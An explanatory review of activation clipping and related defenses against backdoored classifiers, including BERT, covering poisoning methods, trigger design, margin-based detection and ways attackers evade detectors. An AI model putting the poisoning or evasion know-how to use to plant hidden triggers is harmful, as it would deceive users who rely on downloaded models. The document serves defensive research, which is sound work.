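# Activation clipping as a defense against backdoored neural networks

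## Backdoors in classifiers and what an activation cap does

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a classifier. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger, the model returns the label the attacker wants, called the target class. Activation clipping is one way to repair a model that may contain a backdoor. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and caps how strongly the network's internal units can respond. This defense is based on the assumption that triggers work by pushing some of those units far above their usual range.

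Backdoors are a practical worry because many people use neural networks they did not train. Training takes a lot of computing, so users often pay someone else to do it or download a trained model from a public repository. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that in both cases a dishonest supplier can deliver a network that passes the customer's accuracy checks but misclassifies inputs containing the attacker's trigger.

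### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The classic way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker copies a sample of the training examples, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them as the target class, and mixes them into the training set. Training then proceeds as usual. The poisoned copies have little in common except the trigger and the wrong label, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that label. It learns the ordinary task from the rest of the data, which is clean.

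Gu and colleagues backdoored a detector of American traffic signs, using 8,612 images in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and they relabeled the stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck to it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the attack worked even when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set.

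In text, the trigger can be a single word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in BERT, a language model that developers download and train a little further ("fine-tune") for their own tasks, such as judging film reviews. The model gave one test sentence, a complaint about a lifeless movie, a 0.10% probability of being positive. Adding the meaningless token "cf" raised that to 100%. They chose rare tokens because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where someone would notice, and fine-tuning would tend to overwrite the backdoor.

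This attack was harder than the one on traffic signs because it had to survive that fine-tuning, which the attackers did not control. In the easiest setting, where the attackers had the user's fine-tuning data, one version of the attack flipped the model's label on every negative review they tested. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean reviews was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model.

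Other attackers have used triggers that a person would struggle to spot, such as a faint pattern across the whole image, a slight warping of it, or a particular sentence structure or writing style.

### Measuring the attack and the repair

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Testers normally exclude inputs that already belong to that class, since those would count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. The ASR need not reach zero, since even the unpoisoned review classifier of Kurita and colleagues labeled 4.2% of negative reviews containing the trigger words as positive,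 presumably through ordinary error.

Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, lists it as robust accuracy, and some papers on capping abbreviate it as PACC. It matters because the ASR measures only how often the model gives one particular wrong answer. If a repaired model reads the stop sign with the yellow note as a warning sign, the ASR falls even though the car still does not stop.

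A repair can look successful on attack success rate (ASR) alone and still leave many images misclassified. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) compared several repairs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color images in ten classes. One of them, Neural Attention Distillation, trains the network further on clean images. Against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, it cut the average ASR from 94.26% to 5.96%. However, recovered accuracy was only 72.07%, so about 22% of the triggered images were assigned to neither their true class nor the attacker's target. Clean accuracy also fell from 90.65% to 79.92%.

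Clean accuracy can also hide damage, because it is an average and may barely change when a repair harms one class in ten. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) raises this objection to the usual protocol and cites earlier work in which unlearning a backdoor hurt the target class more than the others. The attack itself had a similar effect in the traffic-sign results, where average accuracy fell by 0.7 points while accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

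A network can have a low ASR and still contain the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes an attack that reactivates the backdoor in repaired models using only queries, by exploiting traces that the repair left behind. Capping is also vulnerable because it leaves the weights that encode the backdoor unchanged, so anyone who removes the caps restores the original model.

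### What the defender has to work with

Capping is a post-training defense, which repairs a finished model without using its training data. The defender has typically downloaded the model or runs an old system whose training data nobody kept. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) describe a defender who has the model and a small, independently collected set of clean examples from every class. This defender has no training set, no trustworthy model of the same task to compare with, and no information about the trigger, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

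The size of a "small" clean sample varies from paper to paper. The 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly used 20 clean images per class, and the 2023 ones used 50. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave the defender 5% of the clean training data, or 250 images per class on CIFAR-10. This stretches the rule about training data, because the sample comes from the training set. Cheng and colleagues also assume a stronger attacker, who controls the whole training process, whereas the basic attacker in the 2022 paper can only add poisoned examples to someone else's dataset.

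The defender may be treating a model with no backdoor, so the defense must not lower such a model's accuracy by much. Wang and colleagues proposed their 2022 method for models that a detector had already flagged. The 2023 version dropped that condition, and it lowered average clean accuracy from 91.41% to 87.47% on CIFAR-10 classifiers with no backdoor. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy drops of 0.32 to 2.83 percentage points on six clean models of various designs.

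### The cap on a single neuron

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The most common function in image classifiers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU activations therefore can't be negative, but they have no upper limit.

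The last layer gives each class a score called a logit. A further step turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the predicted class has a positive margin and the others have negative margins.

A cap puts the missing ceiling in place. If a neuron's activation is a and its bound is z, the network passes on

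capped activation = min(a, z)

and the next layer computes with that value. Some invented numbers show the effect. Take a neuron just before the output of a traffic-sign classifier. On clean images its activation stays between 0 and 2.4, and the defender sets the bound at 2.5. The neuron feeds the speed-limit logit with a weight of 0.8, and for a given photograph of a stop sign the other neurons contribute 1.0 to that logit. The stop logit is 5.0.

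Suppose the activation is 0.5 without a trigger. The speed-limit logit is then 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, and the classifier predicts stop by a margin of 3.6. The cap of 2.5 has no effect because the activation is below it. If adding the yellow note raises the activation to 9.0, the speed-limit logit becomes 1.0 + 0.8 × 9.0 = 8.2, and the classifier predicts speed limit by a margin of 3.2. The cap reduces the activation to 2.5 and the speed-limit logit to 3.0, so the classifier again predicts the true label, stop, by a margin of 2.0.

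Clipping can also reduce accuracy on clean images. If an unusual clean image drives the neuron to 3.0, the cap lowers that activation to 2.5 too. If this happens in enough neurons, the model makes mistakes that it did not make before. Tighter bounds clip more clean activations and cause more of these mistakes.

The example also shows that capping works to the extent that triggers drive some neurons above the values that clean inputs produce. We call this the large-activation premise. If the trigger raised three such neurons to 2.4 each, instead of one neuron to 9.0, the speed-limit logit would be 1.0 + 3 × 0.8 × 2.4 = 6.76 and the attack would succeed. Caps at 2.5 would have no effect, so the defender would have to lower them into the range of clean activations to stop the attack.

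In practice the defender caps neurons in nearly every layer, because the defender doesn't know which ones the backdoor uses. Where activations can fall below zero without limit, as in the transformer layers of BERT, the defender also sets a lower bound. The term "clipping" covers both capping alone and using both bounds.

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces an activation at each position. These activations form a channel, and all the neurons in a channel share the same filter. Wang and colleagues give every neuron in a channel the same cap, reasoning that neurons with identical weights should have the same range of activations at every position in the image.

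Sharing one cap across each channel also keeps the number of caps manageable for someone with a few dozen images. The first layer of the digit classifier in *BadNets* has 16 channels of 24 by 24 neurons, so it needs 16 shared caps instead of 9,216 separate ones. Cheng and colleagues, however, use a definition that allows a separate cap at each position.

### How capping differs from pruning and retraining

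Pruning and fine-tuning are two older types of repair that start from the same position. Pruning deletes neurons that look suspicious, which is equivalent to setting their activations to zero for every input. Fine-tuning continues training the network on clean examples of the ordinary task to try to remove the backdoor.

Pruning works well if the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs don't. Cheng and colleagues argue that recent attacks hide it in neurons that also serve clean inputs, which they call hybrid neurons. Deleting such a neuron lowers clean accuracy, and keeping it preserves the backdoor. A cap can limit the backdoor without deleting the neuron. In the example above, pruning would remove the neuron's clean activations between 0 and 2.4 along with the triggered activation of 9.0, whereas the cap removes only the part above 2.5.

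Pruning has produced inconsistent results. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons with low activations on clean images, left an average ASR of 86.49% against a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10 in 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues tested it against a patch trigger on the same dataset, with half as many clean images, and got 3.52%. They note that the share of neurons to remove needs careful adjustment for each case, which may explain part of the difference. This sensitivity is also a reason to be cautious about comparisons in which the inventors of one method tune its rivals.

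Fine-tuning usually adjusts a large number of weights, and a few clean examples provide little guidance for so many changes. This can cause losses like the ten-point drop in clean accuracy under Neural Attention Distillation, in a test that allowed it 200 images per class. Capping fits far fewer numbers and leaves the weights unchanged, so a defender can undo it or combine it with either of the other repairs. It also adds little run time. Cheng and colleagues timed a network on 10,000 test images at 2.79 seconds without caps and 2.86 seconds with them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

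### The methods, 2022 to 2024

MM-BM, from a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, is the earliest capping method covered here. It shrinks all the caps while keeping clean accuracy above a floor. In 2023 the same group published MMAC, which sets the caps to limit margins, and MMDF, an extension that detects triggered inputs as they arrive. UNIT, from 2024, tightens a separate cap for each neuron while keeping the accuracy loss within a limit the defender sets. BadActs, published the same year by Yi, Chen and colleagues, applies the idea to text classifiers and pulls activations into clean ranges with both lower and upper limits.

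## Why a trigger might force large activations

As the traffic-sign example showed, a trigger can succeed by raising the activations of several neurons within their clean range, so the assumption that triggers force large activations needs a justification. *MM-BD* (Wang et al., 2022) offers one based on how networks learn from poisoned data. Its argument predicts an unusually large margin for the target class, but a large margin does not always require large activations.

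### How training overfits the trigger

In a basic attack, all the poisoned examples share one trigger and one label, whereas the natural features of a class vary. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles, at different distances and in different light. Wang and colleagues argue that the network overfits the trigger because it is repeated, learning a far stronger response to it than to any natural feature.

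The attacker needs the trigger to produce a strong response because it has to outweigh all the evidence for the true class. A stop sign with a yellow note on it, for example, still looks like a stop sign. Wang and colleagues describe two effects of overfitting that help the trigger do this. Neurons that feed the target logit reach abnormally large activations, which raises that logit, and the logits of the other classes fall. Both effects widen the margin of the target class.

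To illustrate the second effect, they compared a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with one that had a backdoor. The trigger brightened a single pixel, and the target class was "deer". For each classifier, they searched for the input with the highest possible deer logit. At the inputs it found, the other logits were much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one, even though the search maximized only the deer logit.

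That result comes from one pair of networks, but later results are consistent with it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) compares two versions of a backdoor detector, one that looks for large margins and one that looks only for large logits. The margin version did as well or better in all 19 of the paper's attack settings on CIFAR-10. It would not have this advantage if backdoors affected only the target logit.

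Some attacks generate a different trigger for each image, but Wang and colleagues argue that these triggers still resemble one another in the network's internal representation. Their detector found 8 of 10 such backdoors.

### The 2τ result for a linear model

Wang and colleagues support the argument with a short derivation for a linear model, which computes each logit by multiplying every input number by a weight and adding the products. Call the target class t, and call the true class of the image that the attacker poisons the source class, s. Let D(x) be the target logit minus the source logit for an input x. Suppose that after training, every training example has a margin of at least τ in favor of its label. If x is a clean source image and v is a trigger that the attacker adds to its pixel values, then

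D(x) ≤ −τ

D(x + v) ≥ τ

The first line holds because x has the label s, and the second because the poisoned copy has the label t. In a linear model D(x + v) = D(x) + D(v), so subtracting the first line from the second gives

D(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead of τ and then build a lead of τ for the target class.

The derivation does not use the repetition of the trigger, so it also applies to any two clean training images with different labels. The difference between a bird image and a truck image must also shift the truck-minus-bird score by at least 2τ. But a trigger is a much smaller change. The single-pixel trigger changes one pixel by 75/255 in each color channel, whereas a bird image and a truck image usually differ in almost every pixel. The score must shift by the same minimum amount over a much shorter distance, so the weights must be large in the direction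 of the trigger.

The bound also compares the target class only with the source class, whereas a margin compares it with the highest-scoring other class. If the attacker poisons images from every other class, the bound holds against each of them, and the trigger's margin is at least 2τ. With only one source class, a third class may still score almost as high as the target. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target class has a higher lower bound on its maximum margin than clean examples have. A higher lower bound does not guarantee a higher margin, because the derivation does not rule out a clean class whose maximum margin is far above its own bound.

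### The extension to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, so D(x + v) no longer splits into D(x) and D(v). Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, replace the exact split with a first-order approximation. It uses the gradient ∇D(x), which lists how fast D changes as each input number changes:

D(x + v) ≈ D(x) + v · ∇D(x)

With the same two assumptions about margins, this gives

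v · ∇D(x) > 2τ

The target class's score must therefore rise steeply as an ordinary image of the source class moves in the direction of the trigger. This linear approximation is accurate only for small additive triggers. A patch that replaces a block of pixels can move the image too far for the slope at the starting point to predict the score reliably.

The same appendix explains why clipping might stop the attack. Let T and S be the target and source logits of the network with caps. The approximation then gives an upper limit on the target's lead for a triggered image:

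T(x) − S(x) + ‖v‖ ‖∇T(x)‖ − v · ∇S(x)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the trigger and ‖∇T(x)‖ is the steepest slope of the target logit at x. (The printed formula has a plus sign before the source logit, apparently a misprint, and a later line has the source gradient where the argument depends on the target gradient.) Wang and colleagues assume that the caps barely change the source logit near images of the source class, but lower the target logit there and flatten its slope. A neuron at its cap has zero slope because raising its input no longer changes its output. If the target logit and its slope both fall far enough, the expression is negative and the image keeps its true label. They claim only that this may happen, and that the 2τ inequality "may not hold" after clipping.

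This argument does not cover the simplest kind of cap, which lies above the activations that the clean image x produces. If every cap is of this kind, the capped network is identical to the original around x, so it has the same gradient there and the 2τ inequality still holds. Such caps can stop the attack by clipping activations that the trigger pushes past them, but a first-order approximation at x does not capture this effect. The appendix applies only when some caps are low enough to clip clean images of the source class.

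### One neuron or many

The last layer connects margins with activations more directly. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, plus a constant, so the change in D is exactly the sum of each neuron's change in activation times its weight in D. If the margins are at least τ both before and after the trigger is added, this sum must be at least 2τ, however complicated the earlier layers are.

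Let τ be 5, and suppose the network scores a clean image 5 points higher for the source class than for the target class. The trigger must then shift the margin by 10 points toward the target class. In one possible network, a single neuron with weight 1 produces the whole shift. Its activation rises from 0 to 10, and the target class wins by 5. On clean images this neuron never exceeds 4, so the defender caps it at 4. The trigger now adds only 4 points, and the source class wins by 1.

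In another network, the trigger acts through 20 neurons with weight 1, raising each activation from 1.0 to 1.5. This again adds 10 points to the target class's score, and the target class wins by 5. Activations of these neurons range up to 4 on clean images, so the triggered activations stay within the clean range and caps at 4 have no effect. To prevent the misclassification, the defender would have to set all 20 caps below 1.25, which would also clip activations between 1.25 and 4 on clean images.

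The overfitting argument applies equally to both networks. It requires a large sum but not a large value in any one neuron. With 200 neurons instead of 20, a rise of 0.05 in each would be enough.

The sum can also be large without high activations. Training can increase a neuron's weight, so an activation rise of 2 with a weight of 5 also adds 10 points. The trigger can also switch off neurons that support the source class. If such a neuron has a weight of −1 in D and falls from 5 to 0, the target class gains 5 points, and no upper cap can restore the missing activation. Wang and colleagues found lower logits for the other classes, which could come from this effect or from highly active neurons that have negative weights for those classes, which caps can counter.

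In 2022 their margin-based detector identified 87% to 90% of CIFAR-10 backdoors that used a faint chessboard pattern, but caps fitted to 20 clean images per class left the attack success rate above 99%. These backdoors produced abnormal margins, but their activations were apparently not abnormal enough for the caps to stop the attack.

### Using the margin to detect a backdoor

MM-BD, the detector that gives the 2022 paper its name, tests the first half of the argument. For each class it searches for the input with the largest margin for that class. The search starts from 30 random images, changes the pixels step by step to raise the margin, and keeps the best result. It needs no clean images. The detector then sets aside the class with the largest margin, r, and fits a probability distribution to the margins of the remaining classes. With K classes, the p-value is

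p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

where H(r) is the fitted probability that an ordinary class has a maximum margin below r. A small p-value means that r would be surprisingly large even for the highest of several ordinary classes. MM-BD reports a backdoor when p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

Wang and colleagues first demonstrated the effect on two-dimensional data. Each of three classes was a mixture of many clusters, to imitate the variety of natural features. They trained small networks on 500 points per class plus either 10 or 100 poisoned points, with class 3 as the target. Both networks had about 91% clean accuracy, and the attacks succeeded on 92% and 99% of triggered test points, respectively. In both, class 3 had a much larger maximum margin than the other classes, and the gap was more obvious with 100 poisoned points. The experiment supports the link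 between repetition and margin, but the data were built to have the contrast that the argument relies on. The plots show margins over the plane, so they don't reveal whether a few hidden neurons or many produced the large margins.

On CIFAR-10, with 30 models for each attack, MM-BD detected 77% to 100% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger and the number of source classes. It also falsely flagged 13% of the clean models.

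If overfitting causes the large margin, training that limits overfitting should shrink it. Wang and colleagues tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the weights and adds random noise to each update. They trained five CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger. Margins fell sharply for all classes, but the target class's margin still stood out, and MM-BD detected all five backdoors. They argue that the network must still overfit the trigger's main features for the attack to work.

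The test used a low noise level because more noise severely reduced the attack success rate (ASR). The models had only 58% clean accuracy, compared with about 91% for ordinary training, but their ASR was still 88%. This suggests that a backdoor that survives this kind of training keeps a relatively large margin, though the evidence comes from five low-accuracy models and one trigger.

### Large margins in clean models

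Wang and colleagues looked for causes of large margins other than backdoors and found two, so a large margin is not a reliable sign of a backdoor.

The first possible cause is class imbalance. MM-BD was tested on clean classifiers trained on part of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images in every class except "truck", which had more. It tolerated moderate imbalance but falsely reported a backdoor when the imbalance was severe. Many examples of one class can apparently cause the same overconfidence as many copies of one trigger. The effect doesn't require imbalance, though, because a backdoor still gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ when the poisoned training set had exactly 4,000 images per class.

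The second counterexample is a clean model that Wang and colleagues trained with an extra term in the objective that rewarded a large maximum margin for one class. The model had an ordinary accuracy of 91.42%, yet its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, more extreme than that of the backdoored model on balanced data. They point out that an honest developer has no reason to train a model this way.

These two cases imply that a large margin is evidence of overconfidence in one class, and that a backdoor is one of several possible causes. A more extreme margin doesn't make a backdoor more certain, since the deliberately regularized clean model had the smaller p-value. To find the cause of an alarm, a defender would need other information, such as the class balance of the training data, which a post-training defender doesn't have.

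Large activations may also have natural causes. On point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, MM-BD raised false alarms on 2 of 10 clean classifiers and found 7 of 10 backdoors. Earlier research showed that clean point-cloud classifiers can contain "intrinsic backdoors", patterns that cause misclassification but that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues describe ruling these out as an open problem.

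Clean models with large margins are less of a problem for capping than for detection, because caps may help them too. In the 2023 paper on overfitting, Wang and colleagues tested caps on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier whose most common class had 100 times as many training images as its rarest. Caps fitted to a small balanced sample raised its test accuracy from 73.36% to 80.98%. This fits the idea that caps counteract overfitting in general, but it also means that a benefit from capping doesn't prove a model has a backdoor.

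### Backdoors without an unusual margin

An attacker who controls training can penalize the margin of the target class while keeping the backdoor. With the strongest penalty that Wang and colleagues tried, MM-BD could not detect the backdoor, but ASR and clean accuracy fell somewhat. A second version also rewarded large margins in the other classes, and the resulting model had 88.75% clean accuracy, an ASR of 96.04% and a p-value of 0.34. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes with this version, compared with 35 minutes for the whole of ordinary training. Capping activations still lowered the average ASR to 2.3% against the first version, so it does not depend on the margin being abnormal.

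Attackers may not need to go to this trouble. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, retested MM-BD in 2025 using the lowest poisoning rates that still gave a high ASR. The table compares the 2022 and 2025 results on CIFAR-10 for attacks with one source class. The poisoned shares for 2022 are approximate, calculated from the number of poisoned images.

| Trigger | Poisoned share, Wang and colleagues (2022) | Detected | Poisoned share, Yang and colleagues (2025) | Detected |
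|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 66% |
| Single pixel | 2% | 83% | 3% | 68% |
| Blended patch | 2% | 87% | 2% | 52% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates to the low poisoning rates. That fits the patch trigger and the overfitting argument, since fewer repetitions should cause less overfitting. It does not explain the other two rows, where the poisoned share was at least as high as in 2022. Differences in training may be responsible for those.

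On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected none of the backdoors planted by Bpp, an attack whose trigger is a subtle reduction in the number of colors, although the attack had an ASR of nearly 100%. MM-BD did much better against Bpp on other datasets, detecting 100% of the backdoors in classifiers of German traffic signs and 62% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Results also vary with the network's architecture. In tests of patch triggers on ImageNet models, *ArcGen* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, reports MM-BD scores from below 0.5 to 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

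Yang and colleagues explain the misses by distinguishing between the margin every class gets from its natural features and the extra margin the target class gets from the trigger. If a clean class has very distinctive features, its margin can match or exceed the target's, so the target no longer stands out. Such a class can also cause a false alarm in a model without a backdoor.

To test this, they estimated each class's natural features from 10 clean images per class and changed the search to penalize inputs that resembled them, so that a large margin had to come from something else. On CIFAR-10, detection of the one-source patch backdoor rose from 66% to 96%, and detection of Bpp with one source class rose from 0% to 36%. The share of clean models that passed rose from 86% to 96%. The trigger seems to add to the target's margin, as expected from the overfitting argument, but the addition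 is often smaller than the natural differences between classes.

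## What measurements of backdoored image classifiers show

The overfitting argument does not establish whether a backdoor works through one very active neuron or through many neurons that stay within their usual range. To find out, some researchers compare a neuron's activations on clean and triggered images in a backdoored classifier. A difference means that the neuron responds to the trigger, but the backdoor might work just as well without that neuron. Other researchers force a neuron to a chosen value, delete it or cap it, and then check what the network predicts. These interventions can show whether the neuron affects the backdoor.

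### Forcing one neuron to a high value

Three years before MM-BM, *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced a backdoor detector that relies on large activations in a few neurons. ABS stands for "artificial brain stimulation", after the practice of applying electric current to parts of a brain and observing the effect.

ABS runs a clean image through the network and records the activations. It then selects one neuron, holds the others in its layer at their recorded values, and varies the selected neuron's activation while tracking the logits. If the neuron belongs to a backdoor, some range of values should raise the target logit far above the others, regardless of the starting image. In a ReLU network, each logit is a piecewise linear function of the activation, so it can be calculated exactly. However, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS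 samples activation values instead and adds samples where the slope changes.

For each class, ABS measures how far a neuron can raise that class's logit above its original value, and keeps the smallest rise over all images from other classes. A neuron gets a high score only if it raises the logit on every one of those images. The final score is the largest of these per-class values minus the second largest. This filters out neurons that detect ordinary features, which often raise the logits of several classes at once.

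ABS takes the ten highest-scoring neurons as candidates. For each one, it searches for a small trigger that raises the neuron's activation while changing the layer's other activations as little as possible. If adding the trigger to clean images makes the network assign most of them to a single class, that is evidence of a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models across seven network designs and six datasets. In the backdoored models, the triggers that ABS constructed changed the labels of 77% to 100% of the test images. The rates were mostly much lower in clean models but reached 80% for two network designs on CIFAR-10. Some of the triggers from clean models looked like antlers and made the network predict "deer", so clean networks can also have neurons that give one class a large advantage.

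On average, ABS found between two and eight backdoor neurons per model, depending on the network and dataset. In a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the constructed triggers raised the activations of these neurons by up to 4.86 times their original value, compared with 0.83 times for the rejected candidates. In a small traffic-sign network, the rise was only 0.86 times the original value, so the activations less than doubled.

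These figures are weaker support for capping than they may seem. ABS constructs its triggers to maximize the candidate neuron's activation, so the rises do not show how strongly the attacker's trigger activates the neuron. Each rise is also relative to the same image without the trigger, whereas a cap depends on the highest activations that clean images produce. The neuron counts could not exceed ten, because ABS tested only ten candidates per model.

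The stimulation test is causal, but it shows only that a high activation is enough to produce the target label, not that the attack needs that activation. Liu and colleagues also assume that stimulating a single neuron is enough, and warn that more advanced attacks may violate this assumption.

In Wang and colleagues' 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, ABS detected 97% of patch backdoors with many source classes but only 27% of chessboard backdoors with one source class. ABS relies on the trigger working on images from every class, which may explain part of this gap. This reliance does not explain why ABS detected only 47% of single-color patch backdoors with many source classes.

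### Comparing clean and triggered activations

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared activations on 1,000 images with and without the trigger. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They treated each channel as one neuron and recorded its largest value before the ReLU, because the ReLU would turn all negative values into zero.

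In the ordinary channels they plotted, clean and triggered images gave almost the same distribution of values. In the backdoor channels the two distributions were clearly different, and together they could form two separate peaks. Zheng and colleagues turned this observation into an assumption about every channel. If a share ρ of the training images carries the trigger, the channel's values follow a mixture of two normal distributions:

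(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ′, σ′²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and μ′ and σ′² are those on triggered images. The assumption is that |μ − μ′| is negligible except in backdoor neurons. The absolute difference covers triggers that lower a channel's values as well as those that raise them, but an upper cap can't correct values that are too low.

In *UNIT*, Cheng and colleagues made the stronger claim that activations are much higher on triggered images than on clean ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of eleven attacks, including patches, warping, image filters and triggers generated separately for each image. They used Shap, which divides the credit for a network's output among its parts, to find the 1% of neurons in each model's twelfth layer that mattered most on triggered images. They recorded these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000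 triggered images, then plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which combines many measurements into a few weighted sums that capture most of the variation.

For comparison, they did the same with a clean model, using the patch trigger even though that model had not been trained to respond to it. The distributions of activations on clean and triggered images were indistinguishable in the clean model but clearly separate in the backdoored ones. This is evidence that the backdoors caused the shift in the selected neurons' activations. SHAP measures a neuron's contribution relative to a reference, so neurons that score highly on triggered images are likely to be ones whose activations change. If that selection alone had produced the gap, the clean model should have shown one too.

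However, the control covers only the patch trigger. A filter that changes the color of the whole image could also shift activations in a clean model, but Cheng and colleagues do not report whether it does.

The plots also cannot show how many neurons carry the backdoor, because they cover only 1% of the neurons in one layer, a fraction chosen in advance. The other 99% might include many neurons with small shifts that together matter as much, as in the earlier example where 20 neurons each rose by 0.5.

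PCA also makes the direction of the shift hard to interpret. Suppose the trigger raises one neuron's activation from 1 to 3 and lowers another's from 3 to 1. A principal component that subtracts the second from the first, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71, moves from −1.4 to 1.4. This looks like a large increase, although the total activation is unchanged. Reversing the signs of both weights gives an equally valid component on which the same change looks like a decrease. The plots therefore support a shift among the selected neurons, but do not establish that each one became more active.

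One of the eleven attacks produces large activations by design. The attacker selects a few neurons, constructs a trigger that drives them to very high values, and retrains the network to connect those values with the target class. The other attacks are not designed to produce large activations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that warping triggers produce less distinct activations because they resemble natural features. They also suspect that two recent clean-label attacks, which poison images without changing their labels, cause only very subtle differences.

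An attacker can also reduce the shift deliberately. Cheng and colleagues trained patch backdoors with a penalty on the squared difference between clean and triggered activations in every layer. The strongest penalty reduced this difference from 0.1108 to 0.0015, yet the attack success rate (ASR) remained 100%. The difference is measured over whole layers, so it could be small even if a few neurons still responded strongly to the trigger.

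*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence on direction because it plots each neuron's average activation separately. The measurements come from the last convolutional layer of PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. The highest average activation of any neuron was 0.57 in the clean model and 1.71 in the backdoored one. In the backdoored model, the neurons that Lin and colleagues linked to the backdoor were generally more active on triggered images than on clean ones.

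This supports the large-activation premise for that layer. But an average over images does not show how often triggered activations exceed the highest clean ones. A neuron could average 0.5 on clean images because it stays near zero on most of them and reaches 3 on one class. A triggered average of 1.7 would be well below the highest clean values, and a cap at 3 would rarely change the triggered activations.

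### Deleting neurons and measuring the attack again

Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by what happens when they delete it. They first measure the network's loss on triggered images, using the true labels. The loss is a measure of error, so it is high while the backdoor works. For a network F and a neuron k, the neuron's sensitivity is

sensitivity(k) = L(F) − L(F without k)

where L is that loss. A neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if its sensitivity exceeds a chosen threshold.

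This definition is causal, but it tests one neuron at a time, so it can miss a backdoor spread across many neurons. In the earlier example of 20 neurons that each rise from 1.0 to 1.5, the target class scores 5 points higher than the source class. Deleting one neuron removes 1.5 points, so the target class still leads by 3.5. None of the 20 neurons would have a high sensitivity, although together they produce the whole attack.

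A defender cannot calculate the sensitivity without triggered images, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel's values during training. If the training data were poisoned, the stored statistics reflect both clean and triggered images, and the defender can compare them with statistics from a small clean sample. If a tenth of the training images carried the trigger and it shifted a channel's mean by 5, the stored mean would differ from the clean mean by 0.5.

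They measure this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For normal distributions it is

log(s/c) + (c² + (m − n)²) / (2s²) − 1/2

where m and c are the mean and standard deviation on the clean sample, and n and s are the stored ones. The difference between the means is squared, so a trigger that lowers activations can expose a channel just as well as one that raises them. The method deletes channels whose divergence is unusually high for their layer.

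Zheng and colleagues deleted the suspicious channels from CIFAR-10 models backdoored with seven different attacks. This reduced the ASR from 94–100% to 0.6–7.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. The backdoors in these models therefore depended on a limited set of channels, and the networks could classify clean images without those channels. On TinyImageNet, the same method left an ASR of at most 1.6% for six attacks, but 23.8% for an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass.

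Choosing channels by their largest activations worked much less well in the same tests. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) had reported that a backdoor changes the largest value in a channel's activation map more than it changes measures that add up the whole map. They deleted neurons on that basis and reported a lower ASR with high clean accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues re-tested this method on their seven CIFAR-10 attacks, the ASR stayed between 88% and 100% for six. For the seventh, which gives each class a different target, the ASR fell from 93.9% to 6.7%.

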